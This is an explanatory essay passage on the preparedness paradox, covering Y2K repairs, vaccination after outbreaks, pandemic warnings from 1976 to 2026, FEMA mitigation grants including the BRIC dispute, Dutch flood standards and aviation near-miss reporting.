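Waiting to fix faults until they appear also works better when few others need help at the same time. Suppose a region has 100 programmers who can each fix one fault a day. If 200 faults appear on January 1, they finish in two days. If nobody has prepared and 20,000 appear, they need 200 days. Small firms that waited succeeded partly because large ones had already done their repairs and had staff standing by.

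A repair program can be both necessary and wasteful. Imagine a company with 1,000 systems, a tenth of which will fail if left alone. Repairs cost $20,000 per system. A failure would cost $5 million in any of the 20 critical systems and $5,000 in any of the other 980.

| | Cost of repairs | Failures prevented | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 critical systems | $0.4 million | 2 | $10 million |
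| 980 minor systems | $19.6 million | 98 | $0.49 million |
| All systems | $20 million | 100 | $10.49 million |

Doing nothing would cost the company $10.49 million in failures, and repairing everything would cost $20 million. The best choice is to repair only the critical systems, which returns $25 for every dollar spent on repairs. The total cost would be about $0.9 million, including the minor failures. This is close to what Quiggin recommended.

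Managers often could not tell which systems were critical until they had paid for an inventory, and many had never made one. The inventories also had other uses. One regional office of the British customs service used its inventory to cut its local administrative systems by almost 60 percent.

The evidence supports repairing financial, medical, military and other critical systems, where tests had found dangerous faults. It is much weaker for checking every office machine or urging small firms to pay for full repairs. No one knows how much of the money was wasted, because governments did not compare costs with benefits afterward. Quiggin notes that Australia produced a 17-page report to account for an estimated A$12 billion of public and private spending.

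Much of the waste would have been hard to avoid by 1999. According to International Data Corporation, the United States spent about $34 billion of its $134 billion total that year, so even stopping all work on January 1, 1999, would have saved only about a quarter of the money. To avoid most of the spending, officials would have had to doubt the forecasts in 1997 or 1998, when they had much less evidence. The Senate committee defended its judgment on this ground, saying that the testimony available in 1998 and early 1999 had made the risk of doing too little seem unacceptable.

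### Why fear of blame paid for the repair

Organizations spent heavily on Y2K even though the people who did the work could expect little credit. Quiggin attributes this to managers' fear of blame. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little if waiting saved money but could lose their job if a system failed. Ordering full repairs was safe either way, since a quiet New Year would look like success. If Quiggin is right, companies might have spent the money to protect themselves, contrary to Koskinen's argument that they would not have spent $100 billion on a problem they did not think serious.

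Lawsuits increased the risk of blame, especially in the United States. Jurors could easily understand the fault, everyone knew the deadline, and a complete repair was possible. Quiggin suggests this is why English-speaking countries, which rely more on lawsuits, worried most. Yet some analysts cited by the Senate committee thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States, and Sweden had the highest figure on the Center's index. Litigation can't be the whole explanation, and dependence on computers and pressure from auditors probably mattered too.

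In the formal models, officials neglect a rare disaster partly because it will probably not happen while they are in office. Managers in 1998, however, knew exactly when the Y2K fault would cause failures, and most expected to still be in their jobs then. Programmers had faced the same fault twenty years earlier without that pressure and had mostly ignored it.

### Whether later warnings lost credibility

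Some people have used Y2K to argue against other warnings. Quiggin (2009) recalls in *An echo of Y2K* that self-described climate skeptics had mostly gone along with the repair before 2000, but began citing Y2K as a false alarm as soon as the date passed quietly. The Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, started doing so on January 15, 2000. Thomas likewise says people often cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change.

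These examples show that Y2K became a popular argument, but they don't show that it changed anyone's mind. The climate skeptics who cited Y2K already doubted the warnings they were arguing against. To measure an effect, researchers could remind a randomly chosen half of survey respondents about Y2K, then ask all of them how much they believed a new warning. People would be justified in losing some trust, at least in those who made the forecasts about embedded chips.

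The 2024 poll suggests any resentment is mild. Although most respondents thought the effort had wasted time and resources, more approved than disapproved of how companies and the government handled it.

The CBS News poll of January 2, 2000, offers slight evidence that a quiet outcome can reduce concern even when people credit the precautions. Americans had also feared terrorist attacks that New Year's Eve. Afterward, 59 percent said the government's precautions had prevented attacks, while 32 percent said the threats had not been serious. But the share who expected terrorism to increase in the new century fell from 69 percent in mid-December to 45 percent. Some may have decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought, and others that the government was better at stopping it.

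## Vaccination and epidemic warnings: what happens when the disease stays away

Unlike Y2K, infectious diseases recede and come back, so researchers can measure whether people take fewer precautions when a danger is out of sight. Vaccination rises after outbreaks, but usually by only about one percentage point. The recent decline in American childhood vaccination seems to be due more to distrust than to people forgetting the diseases' dangers.

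### Why demand for a vaccine might follow the disease

Parents deciding on a vaccine can weigh the risk of the disease against the trouble and side effects of the injection. *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999) reviews what happens when they do this rationally and the risk depends on how common the disease is.

Suppose parents dislike the clinic visit and the sore arm one thousandth as much as they would dislike a case of measles. While an unvaccinated child has a 1 in 100 chance of catching measles, the benefit of the vaccine is ten times the trouble. Once vaccination has cut that chance to 1 in 10,000, the trouble is ten times the benefit, and some parents stop vaccinating. Unvaccinated children then accumulate until measles returns and demand for the vaccine recovers.

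Philipson concludes that private demand will not eradicate a disease as long as vaccination costs people something. Of roughly forty vaccines on the market in 1999, only the smallpox vaccine had eradicated its target disease. Subsidies and mandates partly undo their own effect, because each person vaccinated through them lowers the risk to others, who then have less reason to get vaccinated.

This theory assumes that people judge the danger correctly, so it does not depend on the preparedness paradox. Parents who skip the vaccine may know that other families' vaccinations keep measles away, and rely on them. Telling parents the true risk would help only if they had underestimated it.

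People tend to take more precautions when a disease is more common. Philipson describes a study of young American adults that found no difference in condom use between states with more and less AIDS in 1984, before the disease was widespread. By 1988, people in the worst-affected states used condoms more. Married people, who faced little added risk, did not change their behavior as AIDS spread. *Private Vaccination and Public Health* (Philipson, 1996) found that children got their first measles vaccination younger in states with more measles. This shows that parents acted sooner, but not how many would otherwise have skipped the vaccine.

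### How much vaccination rises after an outbreak

Oster (2016), in *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?*, compared whooping cough vaccination rates among children entering kindergarten in the same US counties across different years. After the largest outbreaks, which averaged 150 cases, coverage was 1.2 percentage points higher the next year, an increase equal to 28 percent of the children who would otherwise have been unvaccinated. An outbreak of about five cases raised coverage by 0.4 points, so thirty times as many cases had only three times the effect.

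Parents were probably not responding to a real change in risk, because an outbreak generally did not predict more cases the following year. Oster suggests that many people treat the risk as zero until they hear of a case. This would explain why the first few cases matter most, and why teaching parents that vaccines are safe has rarely raised vaccination, since someone who sees no danger from the disease has no reason to accept even a safe vaccine. The published version, *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2018), calls the response myopic and irrational.

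Publicity seems to matter too. Counties that routinely told the news media about outbreaks had larger increases in vaccination. But attention faded quickly, with Google searches for whooping cough returning to normal within a month or two.

Measles outbreaks have had effects of similar size. In *Measles Vaccination Coverage After a Postelimination Outbreak*, Martoma, Martoma and Majumder (2025) followed a network of children's clinics in central Ohio after an outbreak of 90 cases in 2022. In *Measles Outbreak — New Mexico, 2025*, Stanislawski, Romero and colleagues describe 99 cases, two thirds of them in one county. *Sociodemographic inequalities in the epidemiology and vaccine uptake within a large outbreak* covers an outbreak in Birmingham, England, in 2023 and 2024.

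| Outbreak | What the researchers measured | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough, US counties, about 5 cases | Children entering kindergarten the next year | +0.4 points |
| Whooping cough, US counties, about 150 cases | Children entering kindergarten the next year | +1.2 points |
| Measles, central Ohio | At least one dose by age 7, after 20 months | +0.6 points |
| Measles, Lea County, New Mexico | At least one dose, ages 1 to 18 | +1.1 points |
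| Measles, Birmingham | First dose, ages 1 to 25, compared with a period without an outbreak | +0.5 points |

Only Oster's figures come from comparing many outbreaks. In the other places, health officials also ran vaccination campaigns, so the changes there reflect both the disease and the campaigns.

The Ohio study also found that the share of children who got their first dose on time, between 12 and 16 months of age, stayed at 53.6 percent. This is weak evidence that the outbreak made no difference to parents of babies, because the figure covers children up to age 14, and most of them had passed 16 months before the outbreak began. If ages were evenly spread, only about one in eight could still have been affected. A rise of about 3 points among those children would therefore fall within the margin of error, and that is more than Oster found after the largest outbreaks.

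Dose counts can make the response look much larger than it is. New Mexico gave 55 percent more doses of measles vaccine in the first nine months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. Doses for adults almost quadrupled, while doses for children rose 18 percent, and statewide coverage did not change significantly. In the Texas region where the 2025 outbreak began, doses recorded from January to March rose from 5,104 to 8,189, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Vaccine Uptake Improves Amid Measles Momentum* (2025). Some of those doses may have gone to children who would have received them a few months later anyway.

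### Why coverage kept falling as measles returned

If people vaccinated simply in response to disease, American vaccination rates should have recovered by now. The CDC (2026) counted 285 measles cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026) reports another 5,412 cases and 10 deaths in 2026 by mid-November. The same strain had circulated for at least twelve months, so the United States lost the elimination status it had held since 2000.

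Vaccination coverage among children entering kindergarten slipped from 92.5 percent in the 2024–25 school year to 92.4 percent in 2025–26. Exemptions from vaccine requirements rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, the fourth record in a row, according to the Associated Press' *US school vaccination rates inch down yet again* (2026). KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026) reports that over three quarters of states were below the 95 percent target. Outbreaks may have raised vaccination nearby without offsetting declines elsewhere.

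Forgetting the diseases is one possible reason for the decline. Philipson (2017), in *The Social Value of Childhood Vaccination in the United States*, argues that as vaccines made diseases rare, parents came to notice side effects, real or imagined, more than the diseases themselves. But coverage was still 95.2 percent in 2019–20, after measles had been rare for two decades and when most parents had probably never seen a case. If forgetting were the main cause, coverage should have slipped gradually during those decades instead of falling by almost 3 points in the next five years.

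Forgetting also doesn't explain why exemption rates differ between states. Measles was rare in both Idaho and Connecticut before 2025, but in 2025–26, 17.5 percent of Idaho's kindergartners had an exemption from at least one vaccine, compared with under 0.5 percent of Connecticut's. State law accounts for much of this gap, since Connecticut abolished its religious exemption in 2021.

Parents who skip or delay vaccines mostly cite safety concerns. In a 2025 poll by the health research organization KFF and The Washington Post, 16 percent of parents said they had skipped or delayed a childhood vaccine other than those for flu and COVID-19. Of these parents, 67 percent called side effects a major reason and 53 percent cited distrust of vaccine safety, as reported in The Hill's *1 in 6 parents reject vaccine recommendations*. Few mentioned difficulty getting to a doctor. Fading memory of the diseases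 may still play a part, because parents who had seen measles might have accepted the same side effects.

Distrust can also persist when the disease is nearby. *Initial Public Health Response to a Measles Outbreak* reports that many members of the community at the center of the 2025 Texas measles outbreak distrusted outside institutions and were reluctant to be interviewed. The outbreak reached 762 confirmed cases, and many more probably went unreported.

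Politics affects whom people trust. In the KFF poll, 22 percent of Republican parents had skipped or delayed a vaccine, compared with 8 percent of Democratic parents. James Campbell of the American Academy of Pediatrics told the Associated Press that he mainly blamed the latest figures on confusion over official recommendations in the past year or so. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., previously a leading opponent of vaccines, has repeatedly tried to reduce the childhood vaccine schedule. In early 2026 a senior CDC official called losing measles elimination status the "cost of doing business", according to CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026).

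However, Kennedy's decisions cannot explain most of the decline. Coverage fell by 2.8 percentage points between 2019–20 and 2025–26, and 2.7 of those points were lost by the 2024–25 school year, which began before he took office. The timing better fits the disputes over COVID-19 vaccines and restrictions, although the pandemic also interrupted routine checkups.

Access matters more for some families than the KFF poll suggests. *The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization* found that whooping cough outbreaks led more American parents to vaccinate babies on time, mainly in poorer groups. Worldwide, 13.5 million infants received no vaccine in 2025, according to UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026). In countries where measles is still common, war and a lack of clinics are more likely causes than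 parents forgetting the disease.

Forgetting measles may still have made vaccination coverage fragile. For years, school requirements kept coverage high whether or not parents feared the disease. When some parents lost trust in vaccines, few had memories of measles to weigh against their doubts.

### 1976: a vaccine for an epidemic that never came

Parents decide about diseases that doctors know well. When a new virus appears, officials have to decide before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

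In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of an influenza virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

More than 40 million people received the swine flu vaccine between October 1 and December 16, 1976. Officials then stopped the program because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Epidemiologists later estimated that the vaccine caused about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all. The government had accepted liability for injuries because insurers would not, and it paid tens of millions of dollars in claims. David Sencer, the CDC director who had recommended the program, lost his job in early 1977.

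The warning was a false alarm. The virus did not spread widely beyond the base in the seven months before vaccination began, so the vaccine cannot be what stopped it.

Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans and vaccination would have saved half of them. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2 percent, vaccinating would save 1,000 lives on average, far more than the vaccine's side effects would take. But this argument weakened with each month that the virus did not appear. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review commissioned by the new health secretary, criticized officials for tying the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it. Officials could have stored the vaccine and waited for signs of spread. They had good reason to prepare given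 what they knew in March, but much less reason to start injections by October.

### 2009: a real pandemic, milder than feared

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza virus. Governments bought far more vaccine than people wanted. France, for example, ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people.

Unlike the Fort Dix virus, the 2009 virus spread around the world. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most victims were never tested. Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2012 that the virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year (plausible range 152,000 to 575,000). Ordinary influenza kills roughly as many people in a year, but most of them are old. About 80 percent of the people who died in the 2009 pandemic were under 65.

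Vaccination explains little of the pandemic's mildness. In the United States, the main wave peaked in late October, when the vaccine had only begun to arrive. Poland's government refused to buy any pandemic vaccine, and the country also escaped disaster. The virus was less deadly than planners had feared, and many older people already had some immunity.

Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat to benefit drug companies. In a 2010 report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the British politician Paul Flynn said that governments had wasted large sums and that WHO had not been open about its decisions. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, found that experts who had helped write WHO's guidance on pandemics had taken money from manufacturers, and that WHO had not disclosed this.

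In a 2011 report, WHO's own review committee found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticized WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for not describing the pandemic's severity consistently. The committee's chair, Fineberg, had coauthored the review of the 1976 program. Because WHO had appointed the committee, skeptics could discount its verdict. A separate British review, by Deirdre Hine, judged the United Kingdom's £1.2 billion response proportionate.

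The dispute was partly about what "pandemic" means. WHO's declaration described how far the virus had spread, but the public took it as a forecast of how many people it would kill. Separate estimates of spread and severity, revised as evidence came in, would have made the warning easier to judge afterward.

### 2020: Germany's early success against COVID-19

Germany limited its first wave of COVID-19 better than most large European countries. By the end of April 2020, the disease had killed about 80 people per million there and more than 500 per million in Spain. That month the virologist Christian Drosten, who advised the government, told *The Guardian* that for many Germans he was "the evil guy who is crippling the economy." He said people could see that their hospitals were not overwhelmed and did not understand why shops had to close.

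Drosten was right about the danger. The virus had already overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy and Madrid. Germany was slower to impose strict measures the following winter, and its total COVID-19 deaths rose from about 9,500 at the end of September 2020 to about 70,000 at the end of February 2021. The first wave would very probably have been much worse if nobody had changed their behavior.

It is harder to say whether every restriction was necessary. Critics pointed to estimates by Germany's public health institute that each infected person was already infecting only about one other when a ban on most gatherings took effect on March 23. Defenders replied that the government had already closed schools and canceled large events by then. In a model published in *Science* in 2020, Dehning and colleagues found that infections slowed after each round of measures but began to fall only after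 the ban. The model could not fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of frightened people staying home. An official German review in 2022 concluded that the data were too poor to judge many individual measures. People who said the virus had never been dangerous were therefore probably falling for the preparedness paradox, but those who called a particular rule excessive may not have been.

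They were also a minority. Polls for the broadcaster ZDF that spring repeatedly found that most Germans thought the restrictions were right or wanted stricter ones. Li and Zhou's model of crisis management suggests that one reason may be that Germans could see what the virus did when it got out of control in Italy and Spain, though Drosten complained that some people looked only at Germany.

Those responsible were also rewarded. Support for Chancellor Angela Merkel's party rose from under 30 percent in early March to nearly 40 percent in May, and Drosten received the Order of Merit in October. Voters may have been rallying around their leaders rather than rewarding prevention, since governments in Italy and Britain also gained support that spring despite many more deaths. Still, the German government did not suffer the political damage that the incentive claim would predict. Its measures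 were highly visible, and the threat was in the news every day. In 1976, by contrast, the public had seen the vaccine harm people but had not seen it save anyone.

### Whether preparedness money follows panic and neglect

In its 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, a working group convened by the World Bank described pandemic funding as a cycle in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends.

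US emergency spending fits the first half of the cycle. Congress provided about $6 billion after bird flu spread in 2005, $7.7 billion for H1N1 in 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. But much of this money paid for responding to the outbreaks, and it isn't neglect to stop paying for a response when the outbreak ends, so regular budgets are a better test of whether governments neglect prevention.

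The CDC's main preparedness grants to state and local health departments, which pay for staff, laboratories and planning, fell from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to $675 million in 2020. They rose to $735 million after COVID-19 and were still at that level in 2024. Prices rose by about a fifth between 2020 and 2024, so the grants could buy less in 2024 than when the pandemic began, and less than half as much as twenty years earlier.

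Congress instead increased spending on medical products. Between 2020 and 2024, the annual budget of the federal agency that develops vaccines and drugs for emergencies rose from about $560 million to just over $1 billion, and that of the national medical stockpile rose from $705 million to $980 million. Both increases exceeded inflation. Congress was therefore still funding preparation for emergencies, but it favored vaccines and supplies over the health departments that would have to use them.

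In 2022 President Joe Biden asked Congress for $81.7 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics. Congress did not provide it, although surveys found broad public support for prevention. In 2023 Congress took back about $27 billion in unspent COVID-19 money as part of a deal over the federal debt limit. International funding also fell short. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up in 2022 to help meet this need, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants.

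The Trump administration then made cuts that were deliberate rather than the result of neglect. In March 2025 it moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era health grants, saying that the pandemic was over. Its 2026 budget proposal would have ended the CDC's preparedness grants. In August 2025 it also began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million, which Kennedy justified by disputing how well such vaccines work. Forgetting the pandemic would not explain why officials singled out the technology behind its best-known vaccines.

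By November 2026 the government was again paying to respond to a measles outbreak. CDC director Erica Schwartz told ABC News that the agency had given state and local health departments $100 million to reach the communities where the disease was spreading.

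## Budgets and rules that have kept prevention funded

Congress and the president can cut the CDC's preparedness grants in any annual budget. Some governments have tried to protect prevention from such cuts by writing its funding or standards into law. The United States has loose rules of this kind for natural disasters, and funding for prevention there has repeatedly stopped and restarted. The Netherlands has stricter rules for floods and has kept paying for dikes long after its last great flood.

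### Project Impact and the missing evaluation

FEMA started Project Impact, the community grant program that Healy and Malhotra studied, in 1997. By 2001, nearly 250 communities had joined and FEMA had given them $77 million, according to *Hazard Mitigation* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Much of the money went to planning and publicity meant to persuade residents and businesses to pay for protection themselves. In Tulsa, for example, officials built model tornado shelters and the homebuilders' association promoted them for free.

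On February 28, 2001, President George W. Bush proposed ending Project Impact to save $25 million, saying that it "has not proven effective". The same day, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck near Seattle, one of the first cities to take part (Digital Journal's *Gov. Gary Locke Surveys Damage*). When Vice President Dick Cheney defended the cut on CNN that Sunday, Senator Patty Murray of Washington called in to object, saying that communities with Project Impact money had suffered far less damage than unprepared ones (Office of Senator Patty Murray's *U.S. Senator Patty Murray "Shocked and Outraged" By Vice President Cheney's Remarks* (2001)).

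The earthquake was a poor test of the program. FEMA's new director, Joe Allbaugh, attributed the region's modest losses to building codes that local leaders had passed 20 to 30 years earlier. The earthquake also began 30 miles underground, according to the City of Seattle's *After-Action Report for February 28, 2001 Nisqually Earthquake* (2001). Deep earthquakes usually shake the surface less than shallow ones of the same size. Comparing similar buildings with and without the improvements would have been more informative, but FEMA never completed an analysis of the program's work.

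The White House also complained that communities had left 64 percent of their grants unspent after two years. Senator Daniel Akaka of Hawaii replied that this figure covered only the seven pilot communities, some of which had received the money before they had the staff to use it (Akaka (2001), in *FEMA's Project Impact II*). Allbaugh told senators that "mitigation works", but that Project Impact only built support for it and that FEMA had never compared the program's costs with its benefits. Supporters suspected that the administration disliked the program because it began under President Bill Clinton (Government Executive's *Cuts to disaster mitigation program questioned in wake of hurricane response* (2005)).

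Akaka later said that no formal review supported calling Project Impact "ineffective" either (Congressional Record (2002)). Neither side had proved its case when the program ended. The lack of proof hurt the supporters more, because they had to justify new funding every year.

### Tying prevention to disaster spending

The much larger Hazard Mitigation Grant Program survived the same administration's attempt to abolish it. Since 1988 it had given states money for mitigation after each major disaster, usually up to 15 percent of the federal aid for that disaster. This tied prevention funding to relief spending, which voters reward. If a hurricane brought a state $1 billion in aid, the state could get up to $150 million to buy out flood-prone homes or strengthen schools.

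Timing also helped. The director of a hazards research center told GAO that local political support for mitigation is strongest for about six months after a disaster, and that public support lasts about a year. After Hurricane Floyd in 1999, North Carolina's legislature provided more than $230 million, mainly to buy out homes on flood-prone land. By June 2002, the state had completed 70 percent of 4,500 planned purchases, but the legislature was short of money and had begun trying to take back some of the remaining money.

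In its 2003 budget, the Bush administration proposed replacing the program with a $300 million national competition. It had concluded that 45 percent of the projects from 1993 to 2000 were barely cost-effective or not cost-effective. State officials replied that FEMA required them only to show that a project's benefits equaled its cost, so they often stopped counting benefits at that point, which could make even very good projects look marginal. Congress kept the program but halved the usual share to 7.5 percent in 2003, then restored it to 15 percent in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina.

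The Disaster Recovery Reform Act of 2018 extended the idea to places that had not recently had a disaster. For each major disaster, the president may set aside an amount equal to 6 percent of certain kinds of federal aid, so $10 billion in aid would allow $600 million for prevention. FEMA used the money to start the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) grant program in 2020, and Congress added $1 billion in 2021.

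Under the formula, mitigation does not have to compete for most of its money every year, but the amount depends on past disasters instead of the value of the available projects. The disaster declarations for COVID-19 greatly increased the set-aside, as the Congressional Research Service explains, although a pandemic does not make floods more likely. Applicants still asked BRIC for $15.7 billion over its first four years, more than three times what was available.

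### The fight over BRIC

In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC, which it called "wasteful and ineffective" (Brey, *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear*, 2026). Some criticisms of the program had merit. Rural and poorer communities struggled with the complicated application and the requirement to pay part of the cost (CT Mirror, 2025). BRIC was also slow. By March 2025 FEMA had awarded 1,245 grants worth about $2.5 billion but had paid out only $62 million and closed out 37 grants, according to a GAO report described in Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026). Slow payment left BRIC's defenders with few finished projects to point to, though it does not show that the projects were bad.

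Communities that had been counting on the money knew what they would lose. Highlands, New Jersey, a flood-prone borough of about 5,000 people, was expecting $12 million for drains, pumps and wetlands, or about $2,400 per resident. Without the grant, it had to split up the plan and look for money for each part separately. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican from Louisiana, argued that BRIC saved taxpayers money in the long run, and in July 20 states sued. Prevention money may be easier to defend once officials have promised it to particular places, because local leaders notice if it doesn't arrive.

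FEMA told the court that it had not ended BRIC. Judge Richard Stearns rejected this argument in August and barred the government from spending the program's $4.1 billion on anything else while the case continued (E&E News' *Judge backs Democrats seeking to restore disaster grants*). In December Stearns ruled the cancellation unlawful. Among other things, FEMA had redirected the money to relief programs and refused to provide the minimum prevention funding that the law requires each year (Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*).

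Three months later FEMA had still not reopened applications. In *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order*, Stearns (2026) accepted that layoffs and a budget freeze explained some of the delay, but gave the agency 21 days. FEMA met the deadline, offering $1 billion for two years of grants, with applications due by July 23, 2026.

The states won because the law contained requirements that a judge could enforce, but other parts of it gave the president a choice. Under the 2018 act, the president "may" set aside the 6 percent, and FEMA's accounts showed no new money set aside between March 2025 and April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). The ruling also did not require FEMA to approve any particular grant, nor did it stop the agency from replacing BRIC with another mitigation program.

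The freeze went beyond BRIC. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* found that after March 2025 FEMA approved no new money under any of its mitigation grant programs, except for projects that members of Congress had earmarked. A politician could claim credit for those projects by name, which is not true of most prevention.

By late 2026 FEMA was releasing money again. In October it announced $896 million for more than 620 recovery and mitigation projects and offered another $400 million to reduce flooding (Lawrence (2026), in *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*). But in November it was behind on approving major protective projects in Southern California (CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* (2026)). GAO found that FEMA had typically taken seven to nine months to review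 a BRIC application and award the money. At that pace, communities that applied in July 2026 would wait until early or mid-2027.

### Dutch flood defense

Dutch law limits how much discretion each government has over flood protection. On the night of January 31, 1953, the North Sea broke through dikes in the southwest of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The government appointed a committee, and the mathematician David van Dantzig calculated for it how high dikes should be by weighing the cost of raising them against the flood damage they would prevent. The committee recommended that defenses for the most populous part of the coast be able to withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years.

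The Dutch parliament wrote flood standards into law in 1996. The current version, in force since 2017, sets a maximum chance of flooding for each stretch of the main defenses, with stricter limits where a flood would do more harm. By 2050, nobody living behind these defenses should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

In the Netherlands, 21 regional authorities called water boards look after most of the dikes. Residents elect most of the boards' members every four years. The boards levy their own taxes, which they can spend only on water management, so dikes do not compete with schools for money. When one of their main dikes needs strengthening, the national government pays half the cost from the Delta Fund, which parliament created under a 2012 law. The water boards together pay another 40 percent, and the board that owns the dike pays the remaining 10 percent.

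The standards also let people judge a dike without waiting for a flood. The boards have to check their defenses regularly, and in 2011 about a third of the main ones did not meet the standards. A failed inspection gives officials a reason to act in a year without a flood, much as auditors' demands did before the year 2000.

Memory of the 1953 flood helps explain why the current system of Dutch flood protection began, but it explains less well why the system has lasted. Water boards had existed since the Middle Ages, and the engineer Johan van Veen had warned for years that the southwestern dikes were too low, but the dikes were not raised in time. After the flood, the government funded the work, and mergers gradually reduced some 2,600 boards to the present 21. In 1995, high rivers forced about 250,000 people to evacuate. The dikes held, but the scare sped up work on them.

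But the Delta Fund came almost sixty years after the 1953 flood, when politicians were worried about sea-level rise and most voters had been born after the disaster. In 2014 a review by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found that Dutch citizens took their flood safety for granted. The spending has continued anyway, so it probably does not depend much on voters remembering a disaster or rewarding prevention.

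Geography may matter as much as law in keeping Dutch flood defenses funded. More than half of the Netherlands could flood, including its largest cities, so neglecting the defenses would threaten most voters and much of the economy. A country where floods threaten only a few regions might copy all the Dutch flood institutions and still spend less on protection.

Protected funding also makes it easier to build too much. In 2008 a second government committee proposed making every flood standard ten times stricter. Eijgenraam and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* that such a large increase was worthwhile in only three areas. They estimated that limiting it to those areas would save €7.8 billion. Voters could hardly have detected this waste, since a dike that is higher than necessary keeps them just as dry as one of the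 right height.

### Estimating the losses avoided

American researchers have made similar calculations for mitigation grants. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves*, a 2005 study by the nonprofit National Institute of Building Sciences, estimated that FEMA's mitigation grants from 1993 to 2003 saved society about $4 for every dollar spent. FEMA paid for the study, which included Project Impact's grants. It provided the comparison of costs and benefits that Allbaugh had found missing, but four years after the decision to end the program.

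A new edition, completed in 2019, estimated that 23 years of federal mitigation grants had cost $27 billion and would save $160 billion, or about $6 per dollar spent. That is well below the $15 Healy and Malhotra estimated from county damage records. The sponsors included FEMA, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Economic Development Administration, the International Code Council, the National Fire Protection Association and an insurance industry research institute. Some had a stake in the results. FEMA ran many of the grant programs, and the Code Council publishes the model building codes for which the study found a return of $11 per dollar.

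Estimates like these depend on what would have happened without the project. Suppose a house has a 5 percent chance each year of a flood that would do $200,000 of damage, for an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Raising the house on stilts costs $55,000 and prevents 90 percent of that loss, or $9,000 a year. If the stilts last 75 years and future savings are discounted by 2.2 percent for each year of delay, the rate used in the 2019 edition, the savings are worth about $329,000 today, or about $6 for every dollar spent.

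Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers:

- At a discount rate of 7 percent, which FEMA long required grant applicants to use, the return falls to $2.30.
- If the true chance of a flood is 2.5 percent, the return at the original rate is $3.
- If the owner would have raised the house without a grant, the grant prevented nothing.

Evidence from past floods removes some of this uncertainty. After a flood, investigators can measure how high the water rose on land where FEMA had bought out the houses, then estimate the damage those houses would have suffered. They don't have to guess the chance of a flood, but they still have to assume that the houses would otherwise have stayed there. They also have to include buyout sites that did not flood, or the estimate will be too high.

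The Bush administration's conclusion that 45 percent of projects were barely worthwhile, or worse, could be right even if the average return was $4 per dollar. If 45 of 100 equally expensive projects returned $1 per dollar and the other 55 returned $6.50, the average would be about $4, but FEMA could still have spent nearly half the money better.

Published estimates of prevention's benefits give its supporters an argument, but they did not stop FEMA from canceling its BRIC grant program. Requiring an estimate for every grant also favors projects with measurable benefits, such as drains, over projects such as flood maps, much as bonuses for test scores draw teachers away from other work. According to GAO, mitigation is eligible for BRIC only if applicants can show that it is cost-effective. In 2002, North Carolina officials told GAO that giving every schoolchild in Wilmington a map of flood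 zones had built support for mitigation, but that they could hardly prove a financial benefit.

### Reporting near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

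The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, has collected the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot or controller describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove the names, send out warnings about urgent hazards and add the report to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

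The system has received more than two million reports, and railways have adopted a similar one. American air travel became much safer over the same period, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Suppose an airline has 200 near misses in one year and crews report 30 percent of them, for 60 reports. The next year near misses fall to 150, but crews trust the system more and report 60 percent, for 90 reports. A manager who looks only at the reports would think safety had become much worse. If the airline then pays bonuses for keeping the number of reports low, crews will have a reason to stay silent.

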